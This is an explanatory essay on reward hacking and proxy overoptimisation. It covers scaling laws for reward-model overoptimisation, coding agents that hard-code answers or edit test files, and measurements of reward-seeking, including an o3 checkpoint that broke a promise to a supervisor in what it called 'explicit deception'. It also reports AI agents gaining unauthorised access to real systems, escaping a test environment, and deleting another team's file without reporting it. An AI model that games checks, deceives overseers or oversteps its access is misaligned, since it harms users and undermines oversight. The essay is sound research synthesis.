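A policy can be far from optimal and still leave people better off than before. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore compare performance with two other reference points. The *baseline value*, V_base, is what people can expect if they don't deploy the agent. The *orthogonal value*, V_orth, is what they would get from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

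V ≤ η · V_orth + (1 − η) · V_base

In the computer game Minecraft, the baseline might be the value of a city that a player has built over a long time and is still improving. The orthogonal value would be the value of a world of random blocks, with everything the player built gone. When a robot breaks a vase, its performance falls below the baseline but barely moves towards the orthogonal value. In a small grid world, Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0, so performance has to fall to 3.9 to be catastrophic to degree 0.5.

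An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), argues that a very capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if it maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. In its example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would do much less damage, because it would struggle even to get a change accepted.

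The designer could forbid this behaviour after discovering it, but the paper argues that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Its main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [ V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε)) ]

V is the lowest acceptable performance. ε is a small number that reflects what people could expect if the agent optimised a reward unrelated to their wishes. p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If p is tiny, the designer can't know which good outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to cover a great many alternatives.

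Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. With V at 0.5, ε at 0.01 and p at one in a million, however, the formula gives a lower limit of only about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The argument therefore depends on how small ε and p are, and the paper supports its figures with examples rather than measurements.

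It also depends on how much the agent can infer about some preferences from others. The theorem assumes that the agent can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another, whereas someone who objects to one blackout will probably object to the next. In a second version of the theorem, the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly changes the result, because a group may be no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. That seems doubtful for broad groups, because an agent may have little chance of producing one exact sequence of events on the grid but a good chance of producing some sequence without a blackout.

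Under this theory, imperfect rewards can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' law, which applies to an agent that starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. If some of those policies may turn out to be better than others, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point, provided that optimisation pressure is limited to the right amount. But the theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and amount of pressure exist, and a designer who can't measure the true reward still has to find them.

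## How the gap grows as the reward is optimised harder

Optimising a flawed proxy can help at first and do harm later. To measure whether and when this happens, researchers save copies of a policy as they optimise it against the proxy, then score each copy on a second evaluation that the optimiser never uses. They plot both scores against the amount of optimisation. The second score, often called the *gold* score, stands in for the true reward.

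*Rubric Dropout* reports a typical example of this gap growing. Before testing their remedy, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B using GPT-4o-mini to score its answers against complete medical rubrics. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, would have cost about 20 times as much. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the model's answers to a hard set of HealthBench questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising after the peak, to 72 per cent.

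### Three measures of pressure

The simplest measure is the number of training steps, but a step can change one policy much more than another. *KL distance* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the change itself:

KL = average of ln( probability under the optimised policy ÷ probability under the base policy )

The average is over the optimised policy's answers. If the base policy gives an answer 1 per cent of the time and the optimised policy always gives it, the distance between the two policies is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the policies are identical, the distance is 0.

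Optimisation pressure doesn't require training. In *best-of-n* sampling, the base policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score, so n measures the pressure. If no answers tie, the KL distance is

KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

which gives 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

### Bigger agents and sudden drops

How hard an agent can push a proxy also depends on what the agent is able to do. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the size of the agents' neural networks, and in some tests the length of training or the precision of the agents' actions and observations. They used four simulations: road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine proxies with three kinds of fault:

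- *Wrong weights*: the proxy includes everything that matters but counts some of it too little, such as a traffic reward with too small a penalty for changing lanes.
- *Wrong concept*: the proxy measures something that only seems equivalent, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- *Wrong scope*: the proxy covers only part of the system, such as speeds near the junction where cars merge.

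With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a lower true reward: one of the four proxies with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with a wrong scope.

In four of the five cases the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway, and the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped on the slip road instead. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all eleven travel at 50 miles an hour. If it stops, the other ten travel at 60 and the average over all eleven is about 55, even though one car never joins the motorway. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks and extended the trend would not have expected the change.

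Pan and colleagues found that checking whether a proxy correlates with the true reward isn't enough to prevent hacking. Most of the proxies that led to hacking correlated positively with the true reward early in training and still did, though less strongly, at the end.

The count of five failures depends partly on the researchers' choices. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks made the patient safer but used more insulin, which counted as a failure, although a patient with good insurance would probably prefer the safer treatment. The Riverraid proxy with wrong weights is not among the five, yet its true reward fell when the researchers trained the agent for longer.

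### A reward model in place of people

Language models are harder to study this way because collecting enough human judgements for a whole curve is expensive. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they treated as the gold standard. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

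The gold score usually rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL distance, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the base policy. In the first formula, α is the initial slope of the curve and β is how strongly it bends down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downward bend mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the small reward model was trained on.

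The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ (2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The gain in score there is α² ÷ (4β). If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 and the gain is 1. The KL distance at that point is 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. The table compares this with a better reward model whose β is half as large.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL distance | Gain, β = 0.25 | Gain, β = 0.125 |
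|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

Halving β doubles the height of the peak, but reaching it takes about 24 million answers. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the size of the small reward models increased, so the larger ones gave higher peaks and could be optimised harder. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned hardly anything. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

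The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Its formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning moved the policy a much greater KL distance than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so the same KL distance doesn't mean the same optimisation pressure for both methods. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

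The same rise and fall appears in methods that learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. A simple parabola in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape.

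Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, the gain in gold reward obeys

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min[ K, ln(1 + 2pM) ] )

K is the KL distance allowed, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in quality between answers, and p the fraction of the data relevant to a new request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base policy can't raise this limit, because the data contain no more information about which answers are good. If p is 0.01, 600 comparisons support a KL distance of about 2.6, equivalent to picking the best of 34 answers. With 300,000 comparisons, the distance rises to 8.7, equivalent to picking the best of about 16,000. This 500-fold increase in data less than doubles the maximum gain, from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

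Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. As predicted, the peak grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For their smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted almost as well. They optimised only by selecting or reweighting existing answers, so the result still needs testing in training.

With a synthetic gold standard, researchers can measure how far a learned reward drifts from the judge it copies, with everything else held fixed, but not how far that judge is from what people want. One of Gao and colleagues' examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, and it scored 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold standard was wrong here. The gold and proxy models may also share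 errors, because both are reward models built on the same type of network, and optimisation could exploit those errors without widening the gap between them.

### Training, selecting and rewriting prompts

Developers can also optimise a model's prompt by repeatedly rewriting it and keeping the versions that score best. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares this with changing the model's weights and with selecting among its outputs. The main example has five possible outputs and two faulty proxies. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one.

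| Output | Initial frequency | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true reward starts at 0.31. Wahi models training by letting the probabilities change freely, with a penalty for distance from their starting values that shrinks as the optimisation pressure grows. He models selection as ordinary best-of-n, with up to 4,096 samples. He models prompting with a single parameter that shifts probability towards one end of the list or the other, up to a limit.

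| Method | Highest true reward, proxy A | Final true reward, proxy A | Final true reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A, selection does best with 8 samples. With 100, it picks the rare bad outputs so often that the true reward falls to 0.29, below where it started. Prompting looks much safer because the dial can't concentrate on those outputs. Under proxy B, prompting loses this advantage because the bad output is already common and every method can reach it. There is also no early improvement, as choosing the better of two samples lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on where the proxy's errors are, and the final figures also depend on how far Wahi chose to push each method.

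For the same reason, a policy that has moved further from its base does not necessarily have a larger gap. It may have moved away from the outputs the proxy overrates. But distance limits how much the gap can grow. If a score has a range of M, changing the policy can shift the score's average by at most M × √(KL ÷ 2), and this also applies to the proxy's error. This limit is often too loose to be useful. For the best of 10 answers, the limit is 84 per cent of the range.

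The example of the five outputs is arithmetic rather than a test of real models, but Wahi also cites a case from his earlier work on a production system. After an automatic change to a prompt, the share of explanations that a judge accepted rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. People can read and reverse a prompt change more easily than a change to trained weights, but until someone reverses it, it affects every answer the system gives.

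### Reasoning and coding models

When a program can check an answer, as in mathematics, the proxy's errors may seem too rare to matter. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such checkers and similar graders, and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a checker randomly accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. In one of the studies, by Lv and colleagues, a model reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. (Another model collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed.)

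Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues, also in the review, planted a fault that made a checker accept wrong answers containing "python". The model's accuracy on arithmetic problems ended at 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. A similar fault that accepted wrong answers beginning with "Certainly" left accuracy at 64.3 per cent. The model produced one trigger more readily than the other, and the harm depended on how often it produced the trigger at the start and how much it gained by doing so.

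The curves from real training runs vary in shape. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model according to an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's work. The model's reasoning improved, then its accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. Including known answers for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the reward for a search agent gave partial credit for overlap with the correct answer. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent, so watching for a suspicious rise in reward would not have revealed the problem. The gap can also widen without harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which lenient software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on separate tests.

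*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell early in training as it learned to avoid committing itself to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50.0 to 33.3 per cent. The KL distance in the training log was only 0.007 at step 45. If that figure covered whole answers, the limit above would allow accuracy to fall by at most about 8 points between the two steps. Chance may explain some of the excess, but the logged figure is probably an average over the words in an answer. KL figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable, even when the method is the same.

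Coding agents usually face a different kind of pressure, because they rewrite a program repeatedly until it passes its tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, including writing a database and an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, such as joining two tables or grouping rows, but not the hidden tests, which used those features together. Nearly all the agents' programs passed almost every visible test, but many failed a large share of the hidden ones.

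The gap between the two pass rates tended to grow with program size. The gap that one run in ten exceeded rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, although size predicted the gap only roughly. Extra rounds of work did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a table of stored answers to the visible tests.

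More capable models had smaller gaps here, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found. A likely reason is that a properly written program already passes all the visible tests, so a model able to write one gains nothing by faking it. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, stopping the car earned more than merging, so a better optimiser was more likely to find that strategy. The result also suggests that ordinary bugs cause some of the gap, though Zhao and colleagues count all of it as reward hacking. A weak model may try to build the whole system and fail to make the parts work together, and pass rates alone can't distinguish that from a table of stored answers.

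### When the second score can be trusted

The curves mean little unless both scores measure the same goal. Zhao and colleagues took care that their specification required every combination of features in the hidden tests, and a reference program passed both sets of tests. If the hidden tests had contained new requirements, a gap would have shown only that the agents hadn't been told about them.

Researchers must also keep the second score out of the optimisation. If they save 50 copies of a model and report the one with the highest gold score, they have applied best-of-50 selection to the gold score, and the reported score is likely to be too high. Wahi recommends a final set of test cases that nobody has used to make decisions during development.

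A judge that always scores answers 10 points too high can still show when quality stops rising and starts to fall, because a constant error shifts the whole curve without changing its shape. *Rubric Dropout* uses this argument to treat the falling gold score as evidence of hacking, but attaches no meaning to the size of the gap. The argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. *Rubric Dropout* therefore also examines the answers themselves, which had become more repetitive and template-like.

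Finally, the two scores need to have different errors. If padding raises both by 5 points and lowers the answers' real quality by 2, the gap between the scores stays the same. New questions don't solve this if the same judge marks them, because it will overrate padding there too. A new judge may help, but judges resemble one another. According to a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

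Mahmoud and colleagues found a flat gap of this kind when they trained with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Its score and the panel's score rose closely together throughout training, so by the usual test, optimisation had not gone too far. But the panel used the same rubric as the training judge. When it judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model.

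## What a trained system pursues: the instruction, the reward or something else

Two scores can show that a system's reward no longer matches the quality of its work, but they don't show what the system was pursuing. In 2022 Alex Turner, who compared reward to a sculptor's chisel, argued that reward is not the optimisation target, and that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues it.

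### Reward as a cause and reward as a target

Turner's argument concerns policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. The reward determines how much the algorithm strengthens or weakens whatever in the network produced an action. The network does not need to receive the reward as an input. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing the rubbish, the bin and the position of its arm, so each press strengthens the routines that spot rubbish and carry it to the bin.

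The robot may later discover that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason why it would then try to seize the button, since no press has ever strengthened a plan to obtain more presses. A robot that had learned to pursue tidiness would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually train the robot to press buttons and ignore rubbish.

Training selects for high reward, but it need not produce a system that pursues reward, because it selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always comes with the reward. In the mazes where every door was red, an agent that pursued doors, red things or reward itself would have scored the same. Evolution likewise produced animals that mostly pursue food, comfort and sex, not offspring. These examples show that reward is only one possible target, but not that it is an unlikely one.

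Whether the argument holds also depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to Turner, cites an objection by the pseudonymous writer gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Sorg's worm-eating bird is a simple case, because its designers made reward its target by having it add up the reward along each plan it considered and choose its moves accordingly.

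If Turner is right about policy gradient methods, systems trained with them should often exploit flaws in a task but rarely interfere with the reward signal itself. Turner's follow-up essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, that tried to lead a model step by step to rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Models write the expected answers to software tests into their programs much more often, but Turner counts that as an unintended way of completing the task.

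Turner has withdrawn the part of the original argument which held that a network early in training has no thoughts about reward for the algorithm to strengthen. Language models have already learned about reward from internet text before reinforcement learning begins, so such thoughts can occur from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it. To refute this prediction, a system that could have either the reward or the finished task, but not both, would have to choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself.

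Several readers doubted that the distinction matters much in practice. One pointed out that a deployed system usually has no reward signal to overwrite, so a system that does whatever its grader would have scored highly is about as worrying as one that pursues the reward number. Another suggested that models such as OpenAI's o3 come close to wanting to "solve the task", where solving it can include tampering with the tests. That target is nearer to the reward than to what people intended.

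The candidates come apart only in some situations:

| What the system pursues | Grader rewards what people want | Grader rewards something else | No grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | Does the job | Does the job and loses reward | Does the job |
| The grader's approval | Does the job | Follows the grader | Has nothing to follow |
| Habits that earned reward in training | Does the job | Repeats the habits | Repeats the habits |

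Most tests fall in the first column of outcomes, where all three systems look alike.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a way to tell whether a model is pursuing reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour changes. The boat in the lagoon was not reward-seeking in this sense, because it had no concept of a grader.

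Most of their tests use a choice that makes no difference to whether a program works, such as putting text in single or double quotation marks. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, including news articles and internal memos, set in a world where OpenAI's grader prefers single quotes. It writes as many again in which another authority, such as the users, prefers double quotes.
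2. The researchers train one copy of the model on both sets.
3. They train a second copy on the mirror image, in which the grader prefers double quotes and the users prefer single ones.
4. Both copies write programs for the same tasks, and the researchers compare them.

The result is a difference between two rates:

gap = R(grader prefers single, users prefer double) − R(grader prefers double, users prefer single)

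R is the share of programs with mostly single quotes. If the first copy uses them 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero. Before averaging, the researchers convert each rate p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), because a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. On that scale, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts as much as one from 90 to about 93.

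The documents describe only what each authority prefers. If they had described AI models obeying the grader, the trained copy might have imitated those models. The documents include the second authority because models infer what one authority wants from what another wants. In an early trial with a single authority, the documents described an EU law that required a certain coding style. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that knew only the grader's preference might follow it because it believed users shared it.

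To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In most cases, the method correctly identified whom the version had been trained to please. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did.

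They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the reinforcement learning that produced o3. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the other two. The gap between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

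### Breaking a promise

A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In this test, an agent needs a restricted editing tool to finish its task, but to get access it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then break the promise and finish, or keep it and report that it couldn't do the task. One copy of the model had trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

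| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership regarded a broken commitment as a failure, and concluded that the grader would fail it if the tests failed. It called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out. The gap was also small early in training and large later in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

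Before it trained on any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate. The documents about a grader that rewards finishing therefore hardly changed its behaviour, possibly because it already acted as if graders rewarded finishing. Most of the gap between the two conditions came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty, even though these also described a leadership that wanted the task done. The copy trained on them kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, so someone who tested only that copy would have thought it trustworthy.

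The result counts against the simplest version of Turner's account, in which training strengthens useful routines and the grader plays no part in them. It doesn't meet Turner's own standard for refutation, because the model broke a promise to finish a coding task but did not try to alter its reward. The measurement also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might seek approval for its own sake, or to protect some other aim from further training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first explanation more likely for current models, but notes that a model which behaves well only to please a grader may not do so after deployment, when there is no clear grader to please.

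A first attempt to repeat the finding on another model failed. On 4 December 2026, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* on applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not have made it reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, who needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results, warn that a null result on a new model could mean either. Their evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one training run.

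### Odd and even numbers

Another of their tests needs no special training. The user asks for an odd number, but metadata attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. In a transcript published by Højmark and colleagues, the late o3 checkpoint identified the conflict and disregarded the user's request to meet the grader's criterion. This resembles the choice Turner described between reward and the requested task.

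The transcript is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers chose it as a striking example. A model might also treat a scoring rule in its prompt as part of the instructions, much as GPT-6 Astra may have misread the chess test. Across a wider set of tests for reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader at similar rates, in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts. In the promise test, the two checkpoints differed greatly.

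The most likely reason is that a conflict stated in the prompt looks like a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so its apparent preference for users was an attempt to please a grader. In two comparisons where the user's message described the conflict, GPT-5.5 leaned towards the grader by 19 and 40 points. With a short label added to make the message look like part of a test, the gaps became −9 and −5.

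Implanted beliefs avoid this problem because the prompt no longer mentions a conflict. Højmark and colleagues searched their transcripts for models that doubted the implanted beliefs and found no clear case. More capable models may notice that somebody has altered their beliefs, and the method would then have the same weakness as the prompts.

The o3 checkpoints had also received no safety training, so the 87 per cent figure doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents creates a new model, and the researchers did not check broadly whether it differed from the original in other ways. Some of these problems would affect all the checkpoints alike, so the increase during training is more credible than any single figure.

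### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Højmark and colleagues examined whether models that learn to cheat on one kind of test learn only that trick. They used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of writing loops rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents dealt with coding style and never mentioned test files, so learning to cheat seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

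MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had found a more alarming kind of spread in 2025, reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, none of which the training had rewarded. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

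One explanation is that a model instructed to write a working program but rewarded for rigging the tests learns more than how to cheat. It also learns to pursue reward over what people ask for when the two differ. *Inoculation prompting* tries to prevent this by changing the instruction. During training, developers use the prompt to permit cheating, for example by telling the model to make the tests pass by any means. Rigging the tests then follows the instruction, so the reward no longer teaches the model to defy instructions. Developers leave the permission out after training.

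Inoculation prompting changes the instruction to fit the reward, whereas designers normally try to do the opposite. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, it largely prevented the wider misconduct even though the model still learned to cheat. It does not fix the fault in the reward, so a developer who wants programs written without cheating still has to repair the tests or stop the cheating some other way.

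Later work has questioned how complete the protection is. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy and cite *Conditional misalignment* (2026), in which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues argue that common interventions can hide misconduct until something in the context triggers it. A model treated this way might pass ordinary safety tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. Its misconduct would be harder to discover than that of a model that misbehaves everywhere.

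In 2026, Anthropic treated the problem as unsolved. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and in the first three incidents a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

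The same post links to early research on how reward-seeking arises. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the research found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct, in line with the 2025 result. On 9 October Anthropic followed it with *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which its *Alignment* page describes as a report on examples from testing Claude and from the company's own use of it.

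Incidents like these don't all point to the same goal. A model that does harm for the sake of a narrow task may be pursuing the task as stated rather than a high score. A July incident looks more like the pursuit of a score. InternetUA reports that a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

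### Cheating rates in December 2026

In early December, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that InternetUA reports.

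| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Current models differ so much in how often they cheat that frequent cheating is clearly not an unavoidable result of training on rewards. OpenAI's record suggests that a developer can reduce it quickly. In June the evaluator METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate, from a different test, was 1.1 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the low rate is still some evidence of improvement. For someone choosing an agent for similar work, the rates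 are useful as they stand.

The cheating rates are less informative about what the agents pursue. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In Faisal's example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The agent may have been pursuing a good score, or it may have taken the request literally and missed an unstated limit. Even a high cheating rate therefore doesn't establish that a model seeks reward.

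An average can also hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would have an average rate of 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 per cent. Someone whose work resembled that scenario would face a much higher risk than the average.

A low cheating rate doesn't show that a model pursues the intended goal, either. The late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but not when it believed the opposite. A model that had learned that graders punish cheating would score well on Gray Swan's test whether or not it pursued the intended goal. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents models from learning the answers but doesn't stop them from recognising a test. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a warning that such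 cheating is a bad sign for higher-stakes work. The warning seems reasonable, but good behaviour on low-stakes tasks is weaker evidence that a model will behave well on higher-stakes ones, where the temptation to cheat may be greater.

Some cheating may also go unnoticed. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that detection usually relies on people or language models reading transcripts, and that both can be unreliable. The benchmark instead plants loopholes in computer tasks so that a program can register when an agent uses one. This gives a more dependable count for the planted loopholes, but an agent may avoid those and still find others. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

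How often agents cheat can change sharply with their circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 per cent cheated if the record showed that the teammate's work had been accepted. The habit carried over to new problems with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose earlier record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

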